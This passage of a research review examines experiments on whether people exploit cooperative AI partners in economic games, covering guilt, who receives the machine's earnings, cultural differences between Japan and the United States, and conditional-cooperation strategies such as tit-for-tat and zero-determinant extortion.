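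Under both descriptions, people still expected the AI to be no less cooperative than a human, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. The finding was weaker in Chicken because more people cooperated with the AI than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to somewhat less exploitation, but also to greater risk aversion and more willingness to cooperate with anybody, which seemed plausible during the COVID-19 pandemic.

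All participants in these four experiments played against an AI, so they could only be compared with people who had played against humans the year before. If the pandemic had made people more cooperative in general, a new group playing against humans might also have cooperated more, and the old gap might have reappeared. Without such a group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in Chicken was due to the new descriptions and how much to the timing of the experiments.

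### Returning an act of kindness

A second player in the Trust game can tell herself that she owes the machine nothing because it stood to gain by trusting her. In the ninth experiment, 326 people played the Reciprocity game, where that excuse doesn't apply because the second player can't gain by handing the final decision back. The first player then splits two dollars evenly or keeps both.

At the first step, 86% of people paired with a human and 91% of people paired with an AI let the game continue. The experimenters did not ask for predictions in this game, but continuing makes sense only for someone who expects the second player to be kind. The choices therefore suggest that people expected kindness from the AI at least as often as from a human. In the next step, 55% of the human second players handed the decision back, and the AI did so in 51 of 109 games (47%).

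At the last step, 21 of 49 people (43%) split the money with a human who had been kind to them, and 11 of 51 (22%) split it with an AI. Most people took everything, even from a human. People may have treated humans worse here than in the Trust game because they had more to gain. In the Trust game, keeping all the points earned them only an extra 60 cents. In both games, an AI that had cooperated got a fair return about half as often as a human who had done the same. People who took both dollars reported feeling less guilty when they took them from an AI.

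### How much the design can support

The experimenters set the AI to cooperate as often as earlier human players had, so it was only as benevolent as they were. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected about half the time. Matching the rates made the comparison fair, because the choice that earned the most on average against a human also earned the most against the AI. But it also meant that participants could be certain of the AI's cooperation only as second players in Trust and at the last step of Reciprocity.

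In LMU Munich's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior author Ophelia Deroy describes how people would use a robot that is "cooperative no matter what", but none of the nine experiments told people that they were facing an unconditional cooperator. That omission hardly matters for the second player in Trust, because her choice ends the game and the machine can't respond. It could matter a great deal in a longer relationship, where someone who has seen a machine cooperate once doesn't know what it will do after she defects.

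Another weakness is that Karpus and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. This choice was defensible because both hypotheses predicted less cooperation with the AI, but it halves the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were really no difference. For the overall cooperation rates, the one-tailed p-values were 0.028 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.025 in Chicken. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for Trust and Reciprocity would remain significant, with p-values of less than one in a million and about 0.02. The case for algorithm exploitation is therefore strongest in these two games, where people knew that their partner had cooperated.

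The claim that people expect as much from machines as from humans is also approximate. With about 100 people in each group, even a ten-point difference in their predictions would not have been statistically significant. It is more reassuring that predictions slightly favoured the AI in three of the five comparisons in the table and the human in the other two.

Karpus and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate predictions because people could have used their predictions as insurance. Someone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma might predict that her partner will defect, so that she earns something if he does. Without payment for accuracy, some participants may have answered carelessly. Participants cooperated equally often whether they were asked for the prediction before or after their choice.

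All the participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to two dollars more. Nearly half of the 5,618 people who logged in failed the comprehension tests, which screened out bots and inattentive people, so those who remained had at least understood the payoffs. Another research team had found that workers on this marketplace tend to favour one another. A human partner was likely to be a fellow worker, and such loyalty would widen the gap between how participants treated humans and machines. The results from an American sample also can't be generalised to everybody. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus and colleagues later found that algorithm exploitation doesn't occur in every culture.

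### When the machine acts for a person

In most of the experiments described so far, the instructions did not identify anyone who would receive the machine's earnings. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people in a laboratory play the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. They used both one-shot games and repeated games with a known end.

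In the one-shot games, people were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a human. This conflicts with the 13-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found online. The results may differ because of the person behind the machine, the laboratory setting or a different group of participants. Chance may also have exaggerated the online gap, which only narrowly passed a one-tailed test.

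In the repeated games, people cooperated less with the artificial agent than with humans. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also recorded whether people expected their partner to cooperate, and counted it as exploitation when someone expected cooperation but defected. People exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, even though the agents were acting for a person.

Repetition did not narrow the gap, even though a partner who has been exploited can retaliate in the next round. People may have thought that a machine was less likely to retaliate, or they may have cared less about staying on good terms with it. The measure of exploitation can't separate these explanations, because it records only whether a person expected cooperation in that round, not what she thought would happen after she defected.

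*The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, in which people played repeated games with humans and with an AI trained on games between humans to imitate their decisions. Between 60% and 80% of people cooperated with human partners, and between 20% and 40% with the AI. At the start of each task, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. The experimenters gave them an incentive to report these expectations truthfully, which answers one objection to the unpaid predictions in the online study.

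People can also exploit machines more than they exploit humans while cooperating with both at similar rates. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. Participants cooperated in 50.7% of games with humans and 47.8% of games with AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their motives for defecting differed more. They had expected their partner to cooperate in 29.9% of defections against humans and 41.1% of defections against AI.

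Exploitation rose from about 15% of all games with humans to 21% with AI, while defection by people who expected their partner to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. People trusted the AI slightly more but also took advantage of it more, so the overall defection rate barely changed. An experimenter who recorded only their choices would have found almost no drop in cooperation with AI and might have concluded that people treat machines and humans alike.

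Participants exploited partners labelled female more than partners with any other label, and female-labelled AI most of all. They often defected against partners labelled male because they didn't expect those partners to cooperate. Male participants cooperated less with AI than with humans, mainly because they exploited it more, while female participants treated both about the same. Karpus and colleagues found no systematic effect of participants' gender in 2021, so the difference between men and women needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

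### Older experiments with computer players

Economists had used computer players in experiments for decades before researchers asked whether people would exploit AI. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments, excluding any that hid the computer from participants. People generally played more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against humans. They often learned to exploit the computer, even when they started with little information about its program and the program adapted to their choices. In one simulated market, people outperformed many programs that used simple learning rules, but they couldn't beat one that imitated successful play.

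In early Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, people cooperated more as the computer's rate of cooperation rose. They cooperated more still when the computer's cooperation depended on theirs.

Other studies used public goods games, in which each member of a group can keep her money or pay some of it into a fund that benefits everyone. People contributed about half as much when the other members were computers with choices fixed in advance. Giving in such a group can't encourage the others to give, and it usually makes nobody else richer. Economists therefore concluded that about half of the giving in ordinary public goods experiments comes from confusion about the game. If that is right, some of people's cooperation with machines may also come from confusion instead of goodwill, although the comprehension tests used by Karpus and colleagues should have reduced such confusion.

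The studies in March's review used computers mainly to give experimenters more control, for example by removing doubt about how the other players would behave. Few set out to compare how people treat humans and machines. Together, the studies are good evidence that people become more selfish when a computer replaces a human, but weaker evidence about how people respond to a machine that is kind to them.

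*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed 118 experiments from fields including psychology, economics and computer science. It found that people react to machines socially, but with less emotion than to other people. In some experiments, people returned favours to computers. In others, they shared less with automated partners than with humans, and were more likely to lie about a coin toss for money when reporting the result to a computer than to a person.

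People react less strongly to both good and bad treatment from a machine than from a human. In one experiment, people considered coercion by a computer less unjust than coercion by a human and retaliated less. The detachment that makes machines easier to exploit may therefore also make it easier for them to punish defection without provoking a cycle of retaliation.

### What people expect from language models

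When Karpus and colleagues ran their experiments, most people had never used a chatbot based on a large language model. What people have seen of these models since then may have changed their expectations.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a study of 72 university students in April 2024. Each student played a guessing game with two other students, and later with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both since superseded. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. But if everyone works that out and guesses 33, the best guess drops to 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually lowers it to zero. A low guess therefore usually means that a player expects her opponents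 to reason several steps ahead.

The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the language models. The number who chose zero rose from 3 to 11. When asked to explain their choice, six of the eleven mentioned the models' ability to reason. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. Three of those four were among the 12 students who had done best on the experiment's tests of strategic reasoning, so the expectation wasn't confined to people who had misunderstood the game.

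Both expectations were wrong. Each model had picked 50, so any student who guessed lower won the whole prize. The students always faced humans first, so practice could explain part of the drop. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which students played the three-player game first, the difference in average guesses was no longer statistically significant, though zeros were still more common against the models.

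The prize in the guessing game is the same size whatever the players do, so cooperating can't make them better off as a group. There is also no generous partner to exploit, so the game isn't a social dilemma. But the experiment does suggest that some people expect a language model to be cooperative even where cooperation has no obvious purpose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, that expectation would give a selfish person no reason to cooperate in return.

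Other evidence suggests that good conduct doesn't automatically earn a good reputation. In three experiments with 975 people (Jiang, 2025), participants communicated with candidate partners, some of them bots powered by a language model, and then chose among them. The bots behaved more generously than the humans, but when their identity was hidden, people were no more likely to choose them than to choose humans. People attributed some of the bots' behavior to humans and some of the humans' behavior to bots.

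People sometimes trust a language model less once they know about it. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which an AI made decisions for one of the players. Partners who knew this showed less trust, fairness and cooperation. The mistrust hypothesis predicts this lower trust, but in the Trust game of 2019, first players trusted an AI as readily as a human. An AI that decides for somebody else may raise different suspicions from one that plays for itself, because the partner must consider what its user wants from it as well as how it will behave.

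## Why people return less to a machine: guilt, beneficiaries and culture

In the Trust game, a second player who has just seen her partner cooperate can exploit her partner and get 100 points, or cooperate and get 70. She may cooperate if exploiting her partner would feel bad enough. Let g be the number of points she would give up to avoid that feeling. Exploiting is then worth 100 − g to her, so she cooperates when g is at least 30.

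In the 2019 experiment, about three quarters of second players cooperated with a human and a third with an AI. If the two groups were otherwise alike, then for at least 41 people in 100, g is above 30 with a human partner and below 30 with a machine. We can't tell from their choices how far g falls, because a drop from 35 to 25 changes behaviour in the same way as a drop from 200 to 0.

Several feelings could make up this cost. She may mind that her partner ends up with nothing, or that she comes out ahead. She may think she owes something for a favour. She may also dislike giving somebody less than he expected, which is how economists often model guilt. Any of these feelings could be weaker when her partner is a machine.

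### What people say they felt

After each game, Karpus and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 6 how guilty, angry, disappointed, happy, victorious and relieved they felt. Americans who had exploited a cooperative human in the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. In the Reciprocity game, the two groups differed most in how guilty they felt, as Karpus and colleagues had found in 2021.

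Even a rating of 1.5 is mild guilt. But only people who exploited their partner gave these ratings, and the model predicts that such people mind doing so least. People who would have felt terrible about cheating a human probably cooperated, so the average leaves out their guilt. Many more people exploited the AI, including some whom guilt would have stopped from exploiting a human. The true difference in guilt is therefore probably larger than the difference in ratings.

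Another weakness of the ratings is that people gave them after taking the money. They may have talked themselves out of feeling guilty, which may be easier when the partner is a machine. Low guilt would then be partly a result of taking the money rather than a cause of it.

Brain-imaging research offers evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) describes a study in which people played rock-paper-scissors in a scanner. The medial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people work out what others are thinking, became active when they played a human but not when they played a machine with a known program. This may be because there is little to guess about an opponent whose program you know. Another study found that unfair offers from humans produced a stronger response than unfair offers from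 machines in the anterior insula, a region associated with negative emotion. That result is more relevant, though it concerns anger at being treated badly more than guilt about treating somebody else badly.

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. People were less generous towards artificial agents than towards humans, by a medium-to-large margin. They also showed less moral engagement, a category that includes guilt, by a small-to-medium margin. They trusted both about equally when they had to rely on a partner, which fits the results of the Trust game. The paper found no overall difference in what it calls strategic economic behaviour, meaning deliberate choices in economic games where each player's result depends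 on the other's. This fits less neatly, and it means that people evidently don't treat machines worse in every game.

### Who gets the machine's money

With a machine partner, g may be low because nobody receives the points. To test this, von Schenk and colleagues varied what happened to the machine's earnings. They recruited 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of them as decision makers, and randomly assigned them to six versions of the experiment.

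Each decision maker chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money, one of which was always better for her. Some played a dictator game, in which the partner has no say. Others played a game in which the partner moved first and could either settle the outcome or leave the choice to the decision maker. Leaving her the choice was kind or unkind, depending on the amounts. The machine's first moves imitated those of human players.

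| Partner, and who received its money | Generous choices | Weight on partner's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who kept it | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine, another participant received it | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine, its programmer received it | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine, no information | 14.5% | About 0 |
| Machine, which "earned" it | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine, nobody received it | 9.4% | About 0 |

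People who had a machine partner and weren't told who would get its earnings made generous choices about half as often as people with a human partner. Naming a human beneficiary closed roughly three fifths of that gap. It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer, who had done some work for it, or to a participant who had done none. The remaining gap suggests that people are slightly less generous when their partner is a machine, even if a person gets the money.

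The paper also reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, which measures a gap in units of standard deviation. Compared with the human partner, d is 0.07 when another participant received the money and 0.10 when the programmer did, but above 1 in the three versions without a known beneficiary. These values are hard to reconcile with the percentages, which are a safer guide. The percentage gap for the machine that "earned" its money is about three times the gap for the machine with a participant behind it, yet its d is more than ten times as large.

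We can apply the weights in the last column to the Trust game. In the model behind them, a person who is ahead values an outcome at (1 − w) times her own payoff plus w times her partner's. Exploiting is then worth 100(1 − w) to her and cooperating is worth 70, so she cooperates when w is at least 0.3. (This is equivalent to the welfare weight of 3/7 in the earlier calculations, because 0.3 divided by 0.7 is 3/7.) The average weight of 0.35 for a human is high enough for her to cooperate, but the weight of 0.24 for a machine with a human beneficiary is slightly too low.

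But a second player in Trust is also responding to a favour. When a human partner had been kind, the weight rose by a further 0.13, and von Schenk and colleagues found no difference in this increase between humans and machines with a beneficiary. An extra 0.13 would raise the weight for such a machine to about 0.37, so an average person would cooperate after all. For machines without a known beneficiary, both the weight and the estimated increase for kindness were close to zero. These averages come from other games, so the calculation is rough, but it shows how a modest change in concern can change the choice from cooperation to exploitation.

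When the partner was ahead, by contrast, participants put almost no weight on its payoff in any of the six versions, whether it was a human or a machine. Economists often call the dislike of being behind envy and the dislike of being ahead guilt. In those terms, people envied machines about as much as humans but felt guilty only when a human stood to lose. De Melo and Gratch (2015) had earlier reported the same difference in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*.

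The averages hide large differences between people. A statistical model sorted participants into types, and 73% of those with a human partner fell into a group that disliked being ahead and repaid kindness. When the partner was a machine whose money went to a person, between 52% and 58% did. Another group, which the paper calls spiteful, grew from 11% with a human partner to 55% when nobody received the machine's money. That label may be too harsh, because one option always paid the participant more, and the model might have classified people as spiteful if they took it every time only because the machine's points were worthless.

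### Convenient beliefs about the money

Of the players who learned nothing about the machine's earnings, 42% said afterwards that nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who had no choices to make and no money to gain. Only 18% of them thought nobody received the money, and 21% thought the experimenters kept it, compared with 4% of the players.

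The most likely explanation is that players believed nobody would get the money because this spared them guilt. A different research assistant coded the answers in the follow-up study, which might explain some of the difference, but probably not a fall of more than half.

In 132 of the 160 studies whose instructions the team examined, the instructions did not mention the machine's earnings, and only nine studies gave those earnings to a human. Much of what researchers know about how people treat machines therefore comes from experiments that left participants free to assume that nobody would lose out.

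### Beneficiaries in bargaining

Bargaining experiments also find that a human beneficiary matters, though less consistently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024) that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It generally made no difference whether the algorithm imitated humans or maximised its gains, or whether anyone explained it to them. But people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. The two studies agree about the beneficiary but otherwise disagree, perhaps because a proposer in the ultimatum game has a selfish reason to be fair, since the other player might reject a low offer.

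In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A player who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, but the delay reduced what both would get. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. When the AI's earnings could affect another participant's pay, the average offer to the AI was practically the same, at 38.3.

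Responders did react to who received the AI's points. They accepted 86.0% of its unfair opening offers (those below 50 points) when the points went to nobody, and 97.6% when they could go to a participant. Rejecting an unfair offer from a machine normally hurts no one else, but in the second case it could cost the participant money.

The experimenters told participants only that their own pay might, with some probability, depend on an AI's earnings. Participants had to infer that their choices could affect someone else, and some proposers may not have done so. Proposers were also no more generous even though generosity cost them less on average, since their own bargaining had only an even chance of determining their pay. Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers' strong bargaining position left little room for concern about others to show. The result for responders also needs replication,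 because only 26 people took part in each version, each making several decisions.

People sometimes exploit a machine even when its earnings go to a beneficiary. They exploited agents that earned money for an institution in the 2020 Trust experiments, and agents that earned money for a person in the repeated games run by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues. Karpus and colleagues suspect that people feel less for an institution than for an individual they can picture, because the institution is more socially distant.

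### Japan and the United States

If g depended only on facts about the machine, people everywhere should treat the same machine similarly. In the summer of 2021, Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played in the original experiments. They translated the original instructions and kept the stakes similar. Before collecting data, they predicted that people in Japan would also exploit AI more than they exploited humans, though perhaps less than Americans did.

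In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with an AI that had trusted them, compared with 34% of Americans. With a human partner, the figures were 66% and 75%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with AI and humans almost equally, at 42% and 41%. People in Japan were, if anything, a little less likely to expect cooperation from the AI, so greater faith in it can't explain these results.

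The emotion ratings differed even more sharply. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese participants were also angrier, more disappointed and less happy about their winnings, and they felt much the same whether they had exploited an AI or a human. In the model, g seems to fall much less in Japan when a machine replaces a human, so it stays above 30 for more people.

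The ratings can't prove that guilt caused the difference in behaviour. Karpus and colleagues had no advance hypothesis about emotions and describe the link as a correlation. After they controlled for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory, the evidence that the human–AI gap in guilt differed between the countries weakened from p = 0.031 to p = 0.072.

The paper's abstract also overstates the main finding by calling exploitation "absent in Japan". Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That gap could easily be chance, but the study had only a 23% probability of detecting a real gap of this size. The evidence better supports the claim that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the United States, and even that rests on the Trust game, where the odds of cooperating with an AI relative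 to a human were about four times as high in Japan as in the United States (p = 0.006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among people who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.33).

The study compared only Japanese and American participants, which is too little to establish a difference between East and West. LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release about the study, nevertheless extends the finding to Europe. The Japanese paper also cites research in China in which people found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones. The comparison is further complicated because the Americans had played two years earlier, before the pandemic. However, other Americans were still exploiting AI in the Trust game in 2020, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both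 samples also predate the spread of chatbots, so the figures for either country might differ today.

A more recent study by Fu and colleagues suggests that people in Japan don't treat humans and AI alike in every situation. Participants in Osaka made lower opening offers to the AI than to humans, and proposed an even split to a human 27 times out of 130 but to the AI only 9 times. Opening offers don't measure generosity alone, though, since participants may have expected the AI to accept less.

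A popular explanation for why people in Japan feel worse about exploiting a machine is the influence of animism and of Buddhist ideas about souls in objects. In one survey, people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to apply moral judgments to them. But a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in several Western countries did, so general affection for robots seems a poor explanation. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may more readily imagine a person who gains or loses with the machine. If they do imagine such a person more readily, the cultural difference is partly a difference in beliefs about beneficiaries, and an experiment that names a beneficiary in both countries should find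 a smaller gap between them.

### Faces and expressions

In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada tested whether a face could make people treat a machine more like a member of their own group. They had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against what they believed was a human or a machine. Everyone actually played the same program, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. Its on-screen face looked either typically American or typically Japanese.

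When the face was from the other country, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a machine. When it was from their own country, they cooperated equally with both. The face also showed emotions. A "cooperative" face smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after the program exploited the participant, while a "competitive" face did the reverse. Cooperation averaged about 45% with the cooperative face and 29% with the competitive one. When a foreign face had a cooperative expression, people cooperated about as much with a machine as with a supposed human.

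Participants in Japan and the United States responded similarly in this experiment, and the Japanese showed the same bias against foreign-looking machines. This doesn't directly contradict the Trust results, because the program opened every game with a defection, so people weren't deciding how to treat a partner who had been kind to them from the start. They may have cooperated because a friendly face made future cooperation seem more likely, without feeling any guiltier about defecting. The cooperative face also stayed neutral when a participant exploited it, so the experiment didn't test whether a machine that looked hurt would make people feel guilty. People didn't cooperate significantly more with the cooperative face than with a neutral one, so much of its apparent advantage comes from how little they cooperated with the competitive one.

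De Melo and Terada interpret the bias as ordinary prejudice against outsiders, in this case machines. Karpus and colleagues rejected that explanation for their own results. People usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation in return, but their participants expected as much from an AI as from a human. The two accounts may apply to different situations. Suspicion of outsiders could matter more in a long game that opens with a defection than in a single encounter with a partner who has already cooperated.

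### Whether a programmed partner has given anything up

Another explanation draws on theories that people cooperate because each recognises that the other has given up something for their mutual benefit. A person who trusts a stranger has chosen to put their joint interest ahead of her own. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not see a machine as capable of making that choice. It does what its designers programmed it to do, or what it has learned serves a fixed objective. If the machine gives up nothing by cooperating, the second player has no sacrifice to return and breaks no understanding by keeping the 100 points.

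This would explain why seeing a machine cooperate does so little to make people cooperate with it. But it can't easily explain the results on beneficiaries. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people repaid the machine's kindness when a human received its money but not when nobody did, though the machine was a program in both cases. A defender of the theory could reply that the beneficiary's money was at risk, so there was a kind of sacrifice, even if the machine didn't make it. That reply shifts the emphasis from how the partner decides to who bears the loss. The Japanese results are also hard for the theory to explain, unless people in Japan and the United States have different ideas about what goes on inside a program.

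### Is it exploitation at all?

People who take a machine's points are arguably just being sensible, though the researchers' vocabulary suggests that they are doing something wrong. Suppose nobody receives the machine's earnings in the Trust game. If the second player cooperates, she gets 70 points and the machine's 70 go to no one. If she defects, she gets 100. Cooperating therefore leaves the participants as a group 30 points poorer and makes nobody better off. Most people seem to see it this way. In a survey of 299 people cited by von Schenk and colleagues, respondents rated machines' need or desire for money at an average of 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

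The researchers concede part of this objection. Jurgis Karpus says in the LMU Munich press release that "cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings", and he and his colleagues grant in their 2021 paper that exploiting an AI without feelings may often be rational. The objection seems right for the experiments in which the points went to nobody, and "exploitation" is best read there as a purely technical term.

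Outside the laboratory, though, a machine usually acts on somebody's behalf. Karpus and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever build artificial agents that exist solely for their own sake. A driver who cuts off a delivery vehicle delays someone's groceries, and a supplier who takes advantage of a negotiating program takes money from the firm that uses it. People may not know who benefits from a machine, and companies don't always make it clear. Von Schenk and colleagues looked at two chatbots. Replika urged users to buy its premium version and indicated that it would benefit personally, while ChatGPT explained that it would not, but didn't mention that OpenAI would. Not knowing is a weak excuse for taking advantage of a machine, since players so readily convinced themselves that nobody would lose.

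This reply implies that the wrong in taking from a machine depends on the person behind it. People may be less troubled by taking a few cents from a large company than from a neighbour, and some would say they are right to be. The reply also gives no reason to be considerate to a machine whose losses fall on nobody.

A second reply, which does cover such machines, is that people who get used to taking advantage of cooperative machines might start treating other people the same way. Karpus and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because each person in their experiments played a single game. Experiments on groups of people and machines have looked for such effects directly. If the habit does carry over, defecting against a machine harms the people the player deals with next, even if it harms no one at the time.

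Exploiting a machine may also harm people who deal with it later. Karpus and colleagues point out that future systems, unlike the AI in their experiments, could learn from their encounters with people. A machine that people regularly exploit would then learn to predict exploitation and cooperate less, including with people who would have reciprocated.

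## Agents that cooperate only on conditions

A machine may learn to cooperate less after being exploited, but its designer can also build in that response from the start. Anyone can exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round, whereas a machine that cooperates only on conditions can make defecting unprofitable. However, it will sometimes punish a person who meant no harm. A machine that cares strongly about the other side may be unable to make credible threats, so a designer may prefer to make the response a fixed rule.

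### Tit-for-tat

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs used so far, a self-interested person facing tit-for-tat does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if the chance of another round is at least 3/7, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give four reasons for its popularity. It benefits from cooperators without letting defectors exploit it, it does well with other conditional cooperators, it can return to cooperation after a mistake, and it is easy to explain to a partner. The last is particularly useful in a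 machine that deals with people, because a threat can't deter someone who doesn't understand it.

Recovery from a mistake depends on the partner, though. If a person defects by accident and then goes back to cooperating, the machine defects once and then cooperates again. But if she also follows tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, and they take turns exploiting each other. They then average 50 points a round instead of 70 until another accident breaks the pattern.

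Tit-for-tat's fame is also partly due to the opponents it happened to play. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well across diverse settings.

### When no move is labelled "cooperate"

A player using tit-for-tat needs to know whether the other player cooperated. This is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in most real situations cooperation is a long series of small actions, none of which counts as cooperating or defecting by itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich, at Facebook AI Research, wanted an agent that could reciprocate in these situations as tit-for-tat does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

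In Coins, one of their test games, two players move around a board of 25 squares on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. Both do best if each collects only her own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

The agent first learns two policies, or rules for choosing an action in any situation, by playing many games against a copy of itself. When each copy is trained to maximise its own points, both learn the selfish policy of grabbing every coin. When each is trained to maximise the two players' combined points, both learn the cooperative policy of leaving the other's coins alone.

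When the agent later meets an unknown partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what the partner has gained by departing from it. If the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the game many times from that move and many times from the cooperative one, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards. The partner's estimated gain is

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)

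where s is the current situation, a is the partner's move, a* is the cooperative move, and Q is the total the partner can expect to earn from then on.

The agent adds up these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough to make the partner lose more than she gained, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates, but lets a partner gain more before she is punished. Longer punishments deter better, but do more damage when the agent has misjudged its partner.

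Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if the estimates are exact and the loss of cooperation is harmful enough, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. They then tested the agent in a tournament against rivals that included a grim trigger agent, which switched permanently to selfish play after its partner's first unexpected move.

| Strategy in Coins | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a selfish agent, relative to what a selfish agent gets there | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
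|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Switches between policies | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The switching agent earned nearly as much with its own kind as pure cooperators did, and lost far less to selfish agents. It was the only agent whose partner did better by cooperating than by being selfish. Two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger treated every such difference as a betrayal, so it did no better than a selfish agent. The switching agent ignores harmless differences because it measures what the partner gained. The pattern was the same in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two, so the players do best by gently hitting the ball back and forth.

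In another test, a new agent learned Coins from scratch by playing against a fixed partner and trying to maximise its own score. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, and to cooperate with one that switched between cooperating and defecting. The learner had no opinions about machines and no guilt to overcome, so a competent agent can learn to exploit an unconditional cooperator from self-interest alone.

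Every player in these tests was a program, and dealing with people would raise at least two difficulties. The agent needs information about how much its partner values her outcomes, which she can misrepresent. It also needs a definition of cooperation that matches hers. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximising the combined score, but acknowledged that this may not suit less symmetrical situations, where people also care about how the players share the gains.

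The method is now of historical interest. A follow-up, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), covers games in which players can't observe everything that matters. Designers can now make an agent conditional much more easily by describing the disposition they want to a language model in a few sentences. Researchers have tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 in indefinitely repeated games.

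### Conditions that favour the machine

A machine that sets conditions can also set unfair ones. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a long Prisoner's Dilemma can force the two players' average scores into a fixed relation, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, and they need to remember only the last round. The relation is

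partner's average − l = s × (own average − l)

where l is what the strategy earns against itself, and s, a number between 0 and 1 in the examples here, sets how closely the partner's score follows its own. An extortionate strategy sets l at the payoff for mutual defection and so takes most of whatever the players earn above that level. A generous strategy sets l at the payoff for mutual cooperation and so bears most of any shortfall.

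*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such strategies on people. Each player got 30 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing. The strongly extortionate program used l = 10 and s = 1/3.

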